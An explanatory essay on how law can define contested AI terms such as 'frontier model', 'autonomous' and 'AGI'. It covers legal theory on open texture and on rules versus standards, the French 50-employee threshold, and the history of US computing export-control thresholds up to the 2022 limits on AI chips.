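# Writing AI law around terms that lack agreed definitions: "frontier model", "autonomous" and "general intelligence"

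## How law handles words without settled edges

Laws on artificial intelligence have to name what they regulate, but several of the terms in use have no agreed meaning. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a federal ban on "artificial superintelligence". *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, defines the term partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Gizmodo, citing a statement from Sanders's office, reported that the people in charge of a company that tried to build it could go to prison for up to twenty years. There is no agreed test for whether a system has reached that level.

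Three other terms raise the same difficulty. "Frontier model" is a legal label for the most advanced general-purpose AI models. "Autonomous" describes machines that operate without human control, though legal texts differ on the kind and degree. "Artificial general intelligence", or AGI, roughly means AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Statutes, treaties and contracts attach duties, penalties and money to all three. Lawyers had trouble with words long before AI, and legal theorists can explain fairly well why.

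### Vehicles in the park

The best-known example comes from *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (Hart, 1958), which imagines a rule that forbids anyone to take a vehicle into a public park. H. L. A. Hart, an Oxford legal philosopher, was answering the American legal realists, some of whom doubted that rules decide much at all. A car plainly breaks the rule, but it is unclear whether a bicycle, roller skates, a toy car or an aeroplane does. Hart called the settled cases the core of the word and the doubtful ones its penumbra. Doubts about roller skates do not make the case of the car any less clear. In the penumbra, logic gives no answer, so somebody has to decide whether the thing counts as a vehicle and take responsibility for that decision.

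The Supreme Court faced such a doubt in *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), when it held that an aeroplane was not a "vehicle" under a federal statute against taking stolen vehicles across state lines. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, thinks Hart almost certainly took his example from that case.

In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart used the term "open texture" to describe how a general word is clear in ordinary cases but unsettled in cases that nobody foresaw. This happens because lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and so have not fully decided what they want. The council that banned vehicles from the park chose quiet over cars, but it never weighed quiet against a child's pleasure in an electric toy car, because the question had not come up. Whoever rules on the toy car makes that policy choice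 and so settles what "vehicle" means. Hart thought it unwise for a council to try to fix every answer beforehand, since it would be settling the issues "in advance, but also in the dark".

The phrase "open texture" came from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, who wrote in German of *Porosität der Begriffe*, the porosity of concepts. William Kneale suggested the English version, according to *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023). Waismann's own examples, quoted at length in Shapiro and Roberts's *Open Texture and Analyticity* (2019), are stranger than Hart's. If a cat grew to a gigantic size or came back from the dead, past use of the word "cat" wouldn't settle whether it was an odd cat or a new species. Shapiro and Roberts explain many such cases as failed assumptions. People long used "mother" on the assumption that one woman supplies the egg, carries the child and (adoption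 aside) raises it. Reproductive technology separated the three roles, and past use of the word doesn't settle which of the women is the real mother. Speakers can then decide the matter by convention, let the word split into several senses, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother".

Lon Fuller's reply to Hart, *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), appeared in the same volume of the *Harvard Law Review*. Fuller denied that the meaning of the word alone settles even the easy case. He argued that we know the car must stay out because a noisy car would defeat the rule's purpose, whether that is quiet or the safety of people walking in the park. He then asked about a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, that some local patriots want to mount on a pedestal as a memorial. His second example was a law against sleeping in railway stations. A passenger waiting for a delayed train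 at three in the morning falls asleep sitting upright on a bench. Another man has settled down with a blanket and pillow, but the police arrest him before he falls asleep. Fuller asked whether a judge who fined the second man and freed the first would betray the statute.

Schauer prefers the station example to the truck, since one can argue that a truck fixed to a pedestal is no longer a vehicle, but no one can deny that the passenger is asleep. He also argues, against Fuller, that the truck is a puzzling example only because it is a vehicle; nobody would think the rule barred a memorial bed of poppies. Words therefore have meaning before anyone asks about the rule's purpose. Fuller is still right that the words can give a bad result, and a legal system has to choose whether its judges may depart from them.

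As an example of bad judging, Hart mentions a judge who tests whether something is a vehicle by checking for three features of the standard vehicle: it normally travels on land, it can carry a person, and it can propel itself.

- **A bicycle** fails the test because it has no engine, yet a fast one can injure a pedestrian.
- **An ambulance**, one of the later variations that Schlag (1999), in *No Vehicles in the Park*, lists, passes on all three counts, and surely no council meant to keep it from a heart attack by the pond.
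- **The memorial truck** passes too, if its engine works, and it disturbs nobody.
- **A delivery robot**, a knee-high electric cart that carries parcels along footpaths, fails because it has no room for a passenger.

If the rule is there for quiet, the robot can come in, but if it protects people on foot, perhaps the robot should stay out, especially once there are forty of them. Fuller's method works for the car because both purposes give the same answer, but they give different answers for the robot, and the council never ranked them. Purpose settles the easy cases, but in the hard ones someone often has to choose the purpose first, which is Hart's second handicap again.

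### Vague, ambiguous or contested

Open texture is easily confused with two other defects, vagueness and ambiguity, which need different remedies. Vagueness is doubt about borderline cases on a known scale, such as how many grains make a heap or how tall a man must be to count as tall. Setting a number resolves it, at least for practical purposes. Shapiro and Roberts, for example, suggest agreeing to call a man tall from 1.835 metres upwards. A number cannot resolve open texture, because nobody knows beforehand where the doubt will arise. Ambiguity occurs when a term has two separate meanings, and context usually shows which one is intended. Schauer points out that the phrase "Republican Form of Government" in the US Constitution has not stopped anyone from telling a Republican politician from a Democrat.

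A fourth, deeper problem is that people may disagree about what a term means. Two people who dispute whether a picture is in oils or tempera agree on what "painted in oils" means. But they may not agree on what "work of art" means, in which case examining the picture more closely will not settle whether it is one. Gallie's *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) illustrates this with an imaginary sport that has no scores or referees, in which "the champions" are whichever side plays the game best. One team bowls for speed and another for direction, and each team's supporters call their own side the true champions.

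Gallie set five conditions for a concept of this kind. It must credit a valued achievement. The achievement must have several parts, and people must be able to rank those parts differently without absurdity. The achievement must also be open to change in ways nobody can predict. And each party must know that the others contest its use of the word. Gallie also replied to the objection that the teams are playing different games under one name. He argued that they are in the same contest if they all model their play on a common exemplar.

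"Frontier model" is mostly vague. The scale is familiar, namely how close a model is to the best, but it is unclear how far below the best a model can be and still count. Lawmakers usually address this by setting a threshold for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Some open texture remains, for instance over what counts as "training" when a developer builds one model from the outputs of another.

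"Autonomous" is both ambiguous and vague. It can describe a machine that runs without anyone intervening, or an agent that chooses its own ends. The law firm Linklaters, in *EU – Guidance on "AI systems"* (2025), complained that the EU's requirement of "autonomy" seems to come from philosophy, not computer science. A drafter who settles on the first sense still has to say how much human involvement is too much. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2019, quoted in Schuett's *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019), refers to systems that perform tasks "without significant human oversight", which leaves the meaning of "significant" open to dispute.

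"AGI" is the least settled of these terms. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects competing definitions. One, from 1997, requires systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can serve in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Another requires only the intelligence of an average human. A system that drafts contracts better than most lawyers but could not run a machine shop arguably meets the second definition but not the first.

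*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that "general intelligence" is a contested concept in Gallie's sense. When researchers announced in 2023 that they had seen "sparks" of AGI in OpenAI's GPT-4, people largely agreed about what the model could do but disagreed about whether it counted as AGI. Gallie's account fits well, though not perfectly. Human intelligence can serve as the common exemplar, and rival camps rank its parts differently. But Gallie had terms of praise in mind, and a legislator who puts "superintelligence" into a criminal ban is naming a danger. Either way, more capable systems will not by themselves settle what the word means in court.

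### What a statutory definition does

Gallie noted that a philosopher might propose a meaning to which the disputants could agree to conform. A legislature can stipulate what a word means for the purposes of one law without waiting for experts to agree. The effect depends on whether the definition uses "means" or "includes". "Vehicle means a car, bus or motorcycle" limits the term to those three, so a delivery robot is excluded. "Vehicle includes a delivery robot" adds the robot to the ordinary meaning, which leaves open whether roller skates count.

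Stipulating a definition works best for words that have no everyday meaning. Schauer contrasts "bailment", which hardly anyone but lawyers uses, with "speech" and "contract", which have both an everyday and a legal meaning. "Autonomous" and "intelligence" are like "speech" because people bring their own sense of these words to the text, however the law defines them.

Drafters can define a term in several ways. They can list what counts, as the European Commission did in 2021 with the AI techniques in an annex to its proposed AI Act. They can name a property, as the OECD did when it defined AI by the ability to make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions". O'Shaughnessy (2022), in *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI Is Agreeing on a Definition*, observes that this arguably leaves out systems that generate pictures or text. EU drafters later added the word "content". Drafters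 can also set a number, or name somebody to decide what the term covers. Hart described legislatures that require an industry to charge a "fair rate" and have an administrative body specify that rate before anyone faces a penalty. Such a grant of power to define or update a term is called a delegation.

Suppose the park council replaces its ban on "vehicles" with a ban on every powered machine over 50 kilograms. Weight is now a proxy, a measurable property that stands in for the noise and danger the council wants to prevent, and 50 kilograms is the threshold. The rule is over-inclusive because it covers ambulances, which the council has no reason to exclude, and under-inclusive because it misses a loud 40-kilogram petrol scooter. A robot maker who reduces a machine's weight from 52 kilograms to 49 and changes nothing else is gaming the definition. If batteries become lighter over ten years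 and fast, dangerous machines come to weigh 30 kilograms, the rule's coverage will have drifted without any change to its text.

### Schuett's six requirements

Jonas Schuett, a legal scholar, derives six requirements for legal definitions from EU law, US law and drafting practice. A definition should not be over-inclusive, because EU action may not go beyond what its aim requires, or under-inclusive, because then the regulation would not achieve its aim. It should also be precise and understandable, as both the EU principle of legal certainty and the American vagueness doctrine require. The vagueness doctrine invalidates a penal statute if people "of common intelligence must necessarily guess at its meaning". The last two requirements come more from good practice than from law. Officials should be able to apply the definition with little effort, and it should remain usable as technology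 advances.

Schuett concludes that "artificial intelligence" fails the most important of these. Many definitions compare machines with human intelligence, which is itself in dispute. Others are based on achieving goals, so they cover harmless game-playing programs but exclude a self-driving car that fails at its goals because it cannot reliably recognise pedestrians. The term began without a definition. According to *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the proposal that launched the field was meant to secure funding and made no attempt to define intelligence.

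Weitzel's later survey, *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2025), supports Schuett. It reviewed one hundred legal definitions from sixty-two jurisdictions and international bodies. A quarter of the jurisdictions defined AI broadly enough to include a sundial or a dollar-store calculator, and another third did not define it.

Schuett recommends that lawmakers start from the risk they want to reduce and define its main causes, which may be a system's technique, application, or capabilities. He scores these against the term "AI" as follows.

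| Requirement | "AI" | Technique | Application | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | Fails | Fails | Meets | Fails |
| Not under-inclusive | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Precise | Fails | Meets | Meets | Meets |
| Understandable | Debatable | Meets | Meets | Meets |
| Practicable | Debatable | Meets | Meets | Meets |
| Flexible | Meets | Unknown | Debatable | Meets |

None of the three does well alone, so he recommends combining them. A law could, for example, cover police use of facial recognition based on supervised learning (training on labelled examples). He answers the objection that courts cope with imprecise words all the time by arguing that vagueness comes in degrees, that "AI" is among the vaguest terms, and that leaving the definition to judges only changes who has to solve the problem.

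Schuett admits that the scores are his own judgement, and the second row deserves more attention than he gives it. Every approach leaves gaps, and each element that a drafter adds widens them. In 2020, after the pandemic had stopped exams, British regulators used an algorithm to set school grades. The bias complaints resembled those made about modern AI, yet O'Shaughnessy notes that the method was decades-old statistics. A law limited to supervised learning might well have missed it. O'Shaughnessy would therefore start with a broad scope and narrow it only where enforcement requires it or where a specific complex algorithm causes a distinct harm.

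Schuett doubts that any definition of general intelligence could meet the requirements. He suggests regulating capabilities that might lead to it, such as recursive self-improvement, which he defines as "an agent's ability to iteratively improve its own performance". That definition is not obviously safer to use in law, because it also covers a chess program that gets better by playing against itself.

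### New York's task force

In 2017 the New York City Council created a task force on "automated decision systems", the tools that help city agencies decide about services and resources. It was the first such body in the US, according to AI Now Institute's *Confronting Black Boxes* (2019). O'Shaughnessy recounts that a city agency objected at a hearing that the term's definition was so broad it might include spreadsheet formulas. By the end of the task force's eighteen months, he writes, it had gone from asking how the city uses these systems to asking which systems should be subject to oversight.

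The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) recommended building expertise, widening public discussion and setting up formal management of the systems, but conceded that its members had not agreed on every relevant issue. Outside groups found it easier to agree on a definition of such systems, perhaps because they would not have had to apply it to their own software. They had settled on one by August 2018, three months after the mayor convened the task force, according to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (2019), an advocacy group.

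Not everyone accepted the spreadsheet objection. In MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps for AI regulation*, a task force member from outside government defended a broad definition that could include spreadsheets, depending on the context and purpose of their use. This is close to Fuller's idea. A technical description can't distinguish a formula that adds up an office's paper order from one that ranks families for housing. A definition based on application could, but someone would first have to list the decisions that matter.

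## Precise rules against general standards

A legislature can list the decisions that matter before anyone acts, or it can pass a general phrase and let agencies and courts work out the details case by case. Lawyers call a provision whose content is fixed in advance a rule, such as a training-compute threshold. They call one whose content is worked out as it is applied a standard, such as the phrase "without significant human oversight".

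The American legal theorist Duncan Kennedy used the age of legal capacity as a model rule in *Form and Substance in Private Law Adjudication* (1976). A clerk can apply it by checking a birth certificate. The rule is meant to identify people mature enough to be bound by a contract, but age is only a proxy for maturity, so it excludes some sensible seventeen-year-olds and includes some foolish adults. Good faith and due care, which Kennedy lists as standards, express the law's aim directly, but no document can prove that someone has met them.

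### When a rule pays for itself

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the Harvard lawyer and economist Louis Kaplow treats the choice between the two as a problem of cost. He distinguishes them by timing alone. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule before people act, while an adjudicator settles the content of a standard afterwards. The choice therefore affects who pays to settle the law's content and how many times they pay.

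A standard costs less to draft than a rule but more in advice and enforcement. To write a rule on the disposal of dangerous chemicals, officials must study each substance and draw up a list. A legislature that simply forbids careless disposal of "hazardous" substances skips the study and spends very little. But a factory manager with a drum of solvent to get rid of, who could have looked it up on a list, must then hire a chemist and a lawyer to predict what a court will call hazardous. If an inspector later brings a case, the judge must listen to rival experts on toxicity instead of checking a list.

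Lawmakers draft a rule once, but advice and enforcement are needed for every drum of waste. A substance that thousands of factories discard each week should therefore be listed, while one that a single laboratory uses every few years may not need to be. Precise rules also require cases that resemble one another. Careless accidents are common, but their facts differ so much that a code covering all of them would be enormous. Covey (2016), in *Rules, Standards, Sentencing, and the Nature of Law*, gives this as one explanation for why accident law relies on a general duty not to be negligent.

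Kaplow also argues that when legal advice is expensive, many people go without it and guess. If a rule is readable and cheap to get advice on, more people learn what it requires, so they are more likely to comply. Advice matters more to behaviour than trials do, because most acts never come before a judge.

He also distinguishes when a law's content is decided from how complex the law is. Critics often compare a crude rule with a subtle standard and blame the rule for being over-inclusive. But a speed limit could vary with the weather, the hour and the type of road and still be a rule, though a long one. This is right, but no amount of drafting can provide for cases the drafters did not foresee, such as Hart's electric toy car.

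### An invented example

Suppose, using made-up figures, that a rule costs $10 million to write and $1,000 per decision to apply, while a standard costs $1 million to write and $5,000 per decision to apply. A "decision" is any occasion when somebody has to find out whether the law covers an act, and its cost includes advice and enforcement.

The rule costs $9 million more at the start but saves $4,000 per decision, so the two forms break even at 2,250 decisions, when each has cost $12.25 million. Beyond that, the rule is cheaper.

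If the technology changes so fast that officials must rewrite the rule every two years at full cost, they will write five versions over ten years for $50 million. The standard stays as it is, so the gap in drafting costs grows to $49 million and the break-even point rises to 12,250 decisions. An industry that makes 1,000 decisions a year will make 10,000 in that time, which is enough to justify a permanent rule but not one that officials must keep rewriting.

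If the industry instead had five firms, each making twenty decisions a year, the standard would be the better choice even if the rule never needed rewriting, because at 100 decisions a year the rule would take more than twenty-two years to pay off.

| Ten years of regulation | Decisions | Cost of rule | Cost of standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large industry, rule written once | 10,000 | $20 million | $51 million |
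| Large industry, rule rewritten every two years | 10,000 | $60 million | $51 million |
| Five firms, rule written once | 1,000 | $11 million | $6 million |
| Five firms, rule rewritten every two years | 1,000 | $51 million | $6 million |

The table's apparently strong case for standards wherever a few companies work on a fast-moving technology depends on two invented numbers, the cost of a rewrite and the cost of each decision. A rewrite may cost far less than the first draft, since officials already have the staff and the data. At $2.5 million per rewrite, a rule is again the better choice for the large industry, at $30 million against $51 million. Large firms also tend to raise bigger questions. If each decision under the standard takes months of expert work and costs $200,000, the original rule becomes cheaper at the forty-sixth decision, which five firms would reach in about half a year.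 Even with a full-price rewrite every two years, the rule would cost less over the decade. A small number of firms therefore does not by itself favour a standard, because the cost of arguing each case matters just as much.

The cost comparison also leaves out things that matter more than money to the people concerned, such as fair notice of what the law requires, which is the concern behind the vagueness doctrine. The fact that a standard was cheaper to draft is a poor justification for imprisoning someone who guessed wrong about what it required.

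The calculation also treats every dollar alike, whoever spends it. A legal question that costs $5,000 to answer barely affects a company with its own legal department, but it does affect a start-up. This difference favours rules, but only partly, because the large company can also send people to the hearings where officials choose a rule's numerical threshold, and the start-up probably can't.

Catastrophic error changes the answer most. Suppose the rule misses one dangerous case in 10,000 that the standard would have caught, and that case does $1 billion of damage. The expected loss is $100,000 per decision, twenty-five times what the rule saves. This is a fault of the toy version, since Kaplow's own analysis counts the effects of law on conduct. But standards enforced through lawsuits after the harm have a weakness here too. The economist Steven Shavell pointed out in *Liability for Harm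 versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that a firm has too little reason to take care if the damage it might do exceeds everything it owns. A court can't collect $1 billion from a company worth $50 million, which strengthens the case for requirements that apply beforehand.

### Fairness, discretion and the matching reply

Kathleen Sullivan, a constitutional scholar, used the same distinction to explain divisions on the US Supreme Court in *The Justices of Rules and Standards* (1992). She illustrated it with highway driving in *The Jurisprudence of the Rehnquist Court* (1998). Police need only a speed reading to enforce a limit of 55 miles an hour, and two officers will treat identical drivers identically. But the limit forbids a safe 60 on an empty, straight road in sunshine and allows 50 on a wet bend in rush hour. The standard "Drive safely for the highway conditions" could correct both mistakes,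 but one officer might ticket a driver whom another would let go.

Both sides can therefore claim fairness. The rule is formally fair because it treats like cases alike on the one fact it measures, while the standard is substantively fair because it takes account of the facts that make driving dangerous. On discretion, Sullivan observes that each side might claim to be the more modest. Justices who favour rules suspect that judges will use standards to impose their own values. Those who favour standards think it more arrogant to announce a single inflexible rule, and trust precedent and tradition to restrain judges.

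Schlag (1985), in *Rules and Standards*, found that throughout the debate, almost every virtue lawyers claim for either rules or standards comes with a matching vice that the other side can point out. A precise rule lets honest and dishonest people alike know exactly how far they may go. A general standard makes dishonest people more careful, but it may also deter honest people from things nobody meant to forbid. Kennedy traced these pairs to a conflict of values, associating a preference for rules with self-reliance and a preference for standards with altruism and a duty to share. If he is right, cleverer arguments about legal form won't settle the debate.

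The Supreme Court has applied both a precise rule and a general standard to drivers at railway crossings. In *Baltimore & Ohio Railroad v. Goodman* (1927), Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes tried to turn "reasonable care" into a rule by writing that a driver who cannot otherwise be sure whether a train is dangerously near must stop and get out to look. In *Pokora v. Wabash Railway*, seven years later, parked railway wagons had blocked a truck driver's view. Justice Benjamin Cardozo pointed out that a driver who gets out, looks and climbs back in may meet a train that was not in sight when he looked. The Court limited Holmes's rule and returned the question of care to juries.

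American criminal sentencing is a much larger test. Until the 1980s, federal judges chose sentences from wide statutory ranges with hardly any guidance. Judge Marvin Frankel complained in the early 1970s that similar people received very different sentences for similar crimes. Congress responded in 1984 by creating a commission to write detailed guidelines. By one measure, the guidelines worked. Covey cites research that found the expected gap between two judges' average sentences fell from 17 per cent to 11 per cent in the early years.

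Other studies that Covey cites found that racial disparities grew. One attributed the increase to mandatory minimum sentences, which Congress and the states were then adopting. Federal drug law shows how such minimums could increase disparities. From 1986, five grams of crack cocaine triggered the same five-year minimum as 500 grams of powder, and most of the people convicted of crack offences were Black. Even judges who applied those thresholds consistently would have produced a racial disparity. In 2005 the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory.

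Covey concludes that the debate over the virtues and vices of rules and standards is circular, and that neither can deliver sentences that are both uniform and proportionate. That seems too strong. The arguments do cancel out in the abstract, but a legislature chooses for a particular subject, where it can find out roughly how many cases will arise, how alike they are and who will decide them. In sentencing, the differences between judges did shrink. The crack thresholds failed specifically because the weight and type of drug were bad proxies for how much punishment a person deserved.

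### Forty-nine employees

Even a good proxy may get worse once the law relies on it. The best-known evidence comes from France, where a firm that reached 50 employees took on extra duties, such as setting up a works council and a health and safety committee, and following special procedures for collective dismissals.

Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen studied the effect in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), using data on the population of French firms from 1995 to 2007. Firm sizes normally follow a smooth curve, with many small firms and steadily fewer large ones. In France the curve had a bulge just below 50 employees and a sharp drop at 50. More than twice as many firms reported 49 employees as reported 50. The economists used the gap between this curve and the one their model predicted without the law to estimate the law's cost to firms, which they put at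 the equivalent of a 2.3 per cent tax on labour. Their estimates of the loss to the whole economy depend heavily on the model. They came to 3.4 per cent of GDP on the main assumptions, or 1.3 per cent if wages could fall freely.

It is less clear how many of those firms actually stayed small. In *Les seuils de 10, 20 et 50 salariés* (2010), Ceci-Renaud and Chevalier compared the head counts that firms declared on tax returns with counts built from individual workers' payroll records. The break at 50 was much weaker in the payroll data. Apparently some of the firms that declared 49 employees had reported a convenient number instead of their actual head count.

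Staying small and misreporting are different problems for someone drafting a law. An owner who turns down work to stay at 49 employees loses business, and the people the firm would have hired lose out on jobs. An owner who misreports gives up almost nothing, and better records would expose the false count. Another owner might split a firm of 60 into two companies of 30 under the same management, so the law also needs a clause that counts linked companies together. In 2019, France delayed many size-based duties until a firm had stayed above the threshold for five years in a row. A brief rise in staff no longer triggers those duties, but a firm that grows to 80 people can go years without them.

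The general principle is Goodhart's law, which Charles Goodhart formulated in 1975 while he was an adviser at the Bank of England. Central banks had noticed steady relationships between the money supply and other parts of the economy, and hoped to use them to guide monetary policy. Goodhart warned that such a regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the version most people quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

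The collapse may be only partial. Most French firms with 200 employees did not shrink to 49, because avoiding the duties wasn't worth losing that many workers. How much avoidance weakens a threshold depends on how far firms are from it, what the duties cost, and how cheaply firms can change the number without changing their business. Manufacturers have designed computer chips to fall just under an export limit. A threshold may remain effective for years if the measured quantity is expensive to change and officials can check it independently.

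### Gaming a standard

A standard has no numerical threshold that people can stay just below to avoid it. Shiffrin (2010), a philosopher and law professor, argues that the apparent opacity of standards is often a virtue, because someone who has to act "reasonably" or "in good faith" must think about what other people are owed rather than only check a number.

People with something at stake, however, tend to reach the answer that suits them. Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer tested this in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). Pairs of participants read the same case file and negotiated the settlement of a lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist was claiming $100,000 from a driver. When participants knew before reading which side they would represent, 28 per cent of the pairs failed to agree, compared with 6 per cent when they learned their roles afterwards. Since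 the facts and the money were the same, the difference came from how they had read the evidence. None of them needed to be dishonest. A company can likewise sincerely conclude that its own precautions are reasonable, which makes self-serving interpretation harder to police than a false head count.

Companies can also exaggerate what a precaution would cost them, since they know the figure and the regulator usually doesn't. A law that requires every "feasible" safeguard gives them a reason to do so. A fixed requirement gives them less to gain from exaggerating once it is in force, though they may well have exaggerated while officials were writing it.

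General standards can also take years to enforce. In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued IBM under a statute that forbids companies to "monopolize" a trade but leaves the courts to define the word. The department dropped the case in January 1982, saying it had no merit. By then IBM had launched its personal computer, and the market for large computers at the centre of the lawsuit mattered much less. IBM's tactics alone don't explain the thirteen years. Still, a defendant that can carry on with its business until judgment has little reason to hurry, and a late judgment is less useful when the technology changes quickly.

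### Mixed forms

Legislatures can usually combine a rule with a standard that covers cases the rule misses. California has numerical speed limits and also forbids driving faster than is reasonable for the weather, traffic and road. Sullivan's driver on the wet bend now breaks the law at 50. Her other driver, doing a safe 60 on the empty road, still breaks it too, because the added standard doesn't exempt harmless conduct that the rule prohibits. The standard also brings back some of the uncertainty that the number was meant to remove.

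A rebuttable presumption deals with both kinds of error more efficiently. The threshold decides the case unless somebody proves that the result is wrong. American courts, for example, presume that a merger is unlawful if it gives one firm a very large share of a concentrated market (about 30 per cent in the leading case, from 1963). The firms may then show that competition won't suffer. This puts the burden of proof on the people with the best information. It works less well if challenging the presumption is so expensive that only rich firms try, or if officials don't also have the power to regulate dangerous cases below the threshold. The EU uses this kind of presumption for the largest AI models.

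A safe harbour leaves the general duty vague, but anyone who takes certain steps is deemed to have met it. For example, US securities law forbids company insiders to trade on secret information, but gives executives a defence if they scheduled their share sales before learning it. Cautious people get certainty without the legislature having to define every violation. But the safe steps are themselves a rule, and people can game them. Some executives adopted trading plans and sold very soon afterwards, so in 2022 the Securities and Exchange Commission made directors and officers wait at least 90 days between adopting a plan and trading under it.

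When a law lists factors, judges know what to consider but not how much each factor counts. American copyright law gives four factors for deciding whether copying is "fair use", including how much of the work someone copied and how the copying affects its market, so lawyers at least know what evidence to collect. Clermont (2020), in *Rules, Standards, and Such*, would reserve "rule" for tests with a yes-or-no answer and "standard" for tests of degree. By these definitions, a list of unweighted factors is a standard however long it is, because the judge still has to weigh the factors together. The list would be a rule if any three of the four factors were enough and each had a clear yes-or-no test.

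A statute written as a rule can come to work like a standard over time, and the reverse also happens. Police officers make a speed limit less precise when they ignore drivers who slightly exceed it. Courts make a standard more precise when they treat one decision as binding on the next. This lowers the costs Kaplow describes, because the next firm can read the precedent instead of paying for a prediction. Macleod (2026) warns in *Standard Textualism* that when the Supreme Court replaces an open phrase in a statute with its own rule, that use of discretion often matters more than who wins the case. A legislature that leaves a phrase open may therefore end up with a precise rule it never voted for.

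## Export controls that counted computer operations

Export controls on computers provide the longest record of a legal threshold for computing power. In the 1990s, American regulations identified a "supercomputer", or high-performance computer, by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second (MTOPS). Companies needed a licence from the Commerce Department to sell machines above the threshold to certain countries. Officials feared that buyers would use them to design nuclear weapons or manage a battlefield, although weather forecasters used them too. MTOPS was only a proxy for that danger. The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, noted in *Export Controls* (1998) that a higher figure meant more raw speed but not better performance on a particular task.

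### From 195 to 190,000

*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) traces the threshold from 1992. From 1996 the threshold depended on the buyer's country, and the table shows the one for civilian buyers in a group of countries that included China, Russia and India.

| Date | Limit in MTOPS | Background or reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Few supercomputers existed, almost all of them American |
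| 1994 | 1,500 | New technology and more applications |
| 1996 | 7,000 | A Stanford study judged such machines uncontrollable |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Rapid change in the computer industry |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Faster mass-market processors due within six months |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | A machine of 26,000 MTOPS due in early 2001 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | The White House by then favoured ending the controls |
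| January 2002 | 190,000 | A popular 32-processor server reached that level |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years. By 2004 an ordinary new desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least thirty times the threshold for a supercomputer in 1992.

Officials chose the later figures by looking at what was about to go on sale. In August 2000 manufacturers expected to start selling an eight-processor machine of 26,000 MTOPS within months, so the government set the limit just above that, at 28,000. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000), which made the change, called this "a realistic and enforceable control level". It also abolished the separate, lower limit for military buyers, which had rested on the idea that eight-processor machines were harder to obtain or assemble than four-processor ones. That was no longer true.

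A limit chosen this way follows the market and stops reflecting the danger. Engineers had designed the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter, on a Cray supercomputer of 958 MTOPS, and that machine was still as useful for designing fighters after shops began to sell faster ones. Congress had tried to make the president take the danger into account. Its defence authorisation act for 1998 required him to justify each increase by reporting on foreign availability, all military uses at the new level and the effect on national security. But GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) counted 172 known military uses for computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, and the president's report discussed only 22. The justification for a limit of 190,000 MTOPS also focused on availability, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002).

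### Linking ordinary machines

The law also counted the operations of one machine at a time, a problem that raising the limit could not fix. By 1999, engineers had linked readily available computers into clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit adopted the following year. The fastest mass-market processor of 2000 scored between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS. By simple addition, about twenty of them would match such a cluster, though each was far below the limit. GAO called the whole control system ineffective, and its report includes a photograph of a cluster in India.

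MTOPS was a poor measure even of a single machine. It depended heavily on the processor's clock rate and ignored how quickly the machine fetched data from memory, so real performance could differ from the score by a factor of two. It also treated cheap off-the-shelf systems as equal to vector supercomputers, specialised machines that apply one instruction to many numbers at once and matter more for national security. That criticism comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), the rule that finally dropped MTOPS. (The Bureau is the Commerce Department's export-control agency, under a newer name.)

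The new formula, "adjusted peak performance", counts only arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more, in trillions of operations per second. It multiplies the total by 0.9 for vector processors and by 0.3 for others. The threshold was 0.75, which a vector machine reached at about 0.83 trillion operations per second (0.75 ÷ 0.9) and a non-vector machine at 2.5 trillion (0.75 ÷ 0.3).

The weights made comparisons between machines fairer, but the threshold still became outdated. The government raised it again after reports to Congress in 2011 and 2016, as Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers* and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary* record. Old limits also remained in parts of the regulations. The Bureau admitted in its 2006 rule that officials had "repeatedly overlooked" a 500 MTOPS level in a section on processing licence applications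 while raising the main limit several times.

### A two-part test for AI chips

The 2006 formula ignored operations on shorter numbers because the Bureau thought counting them inflated scores without any benefit to national security. Those operations became important with AI. Neural networks can work with less precise arithmetic, so AI chips do much of their work on 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. When the Bureau set its first limits on AI chips in October 2022, it counted operations on numbers of every length.

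Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a chip needed a licence for export to China if it met both of two conditions. First, its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, was at least 4,800. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second meets this threshold exactly. Second, the chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. This condition addressed the clusters that MTOPS had missed. Companies train large AI models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and slow connections leave those chips idle.

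The same rule brought back the word "supercomputer" and applied it to a whole system, so linking small machines no longer avoided the definition. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) restates the definition as a system that can perform 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations per second, or 200 quadrillion 32-bit ones, within 41,600 cubic feet, the volume of a cube about 10.6 metres on each side. Because of the volume limit, an operator could in principle avoid the definition by spacing the racks further apart.

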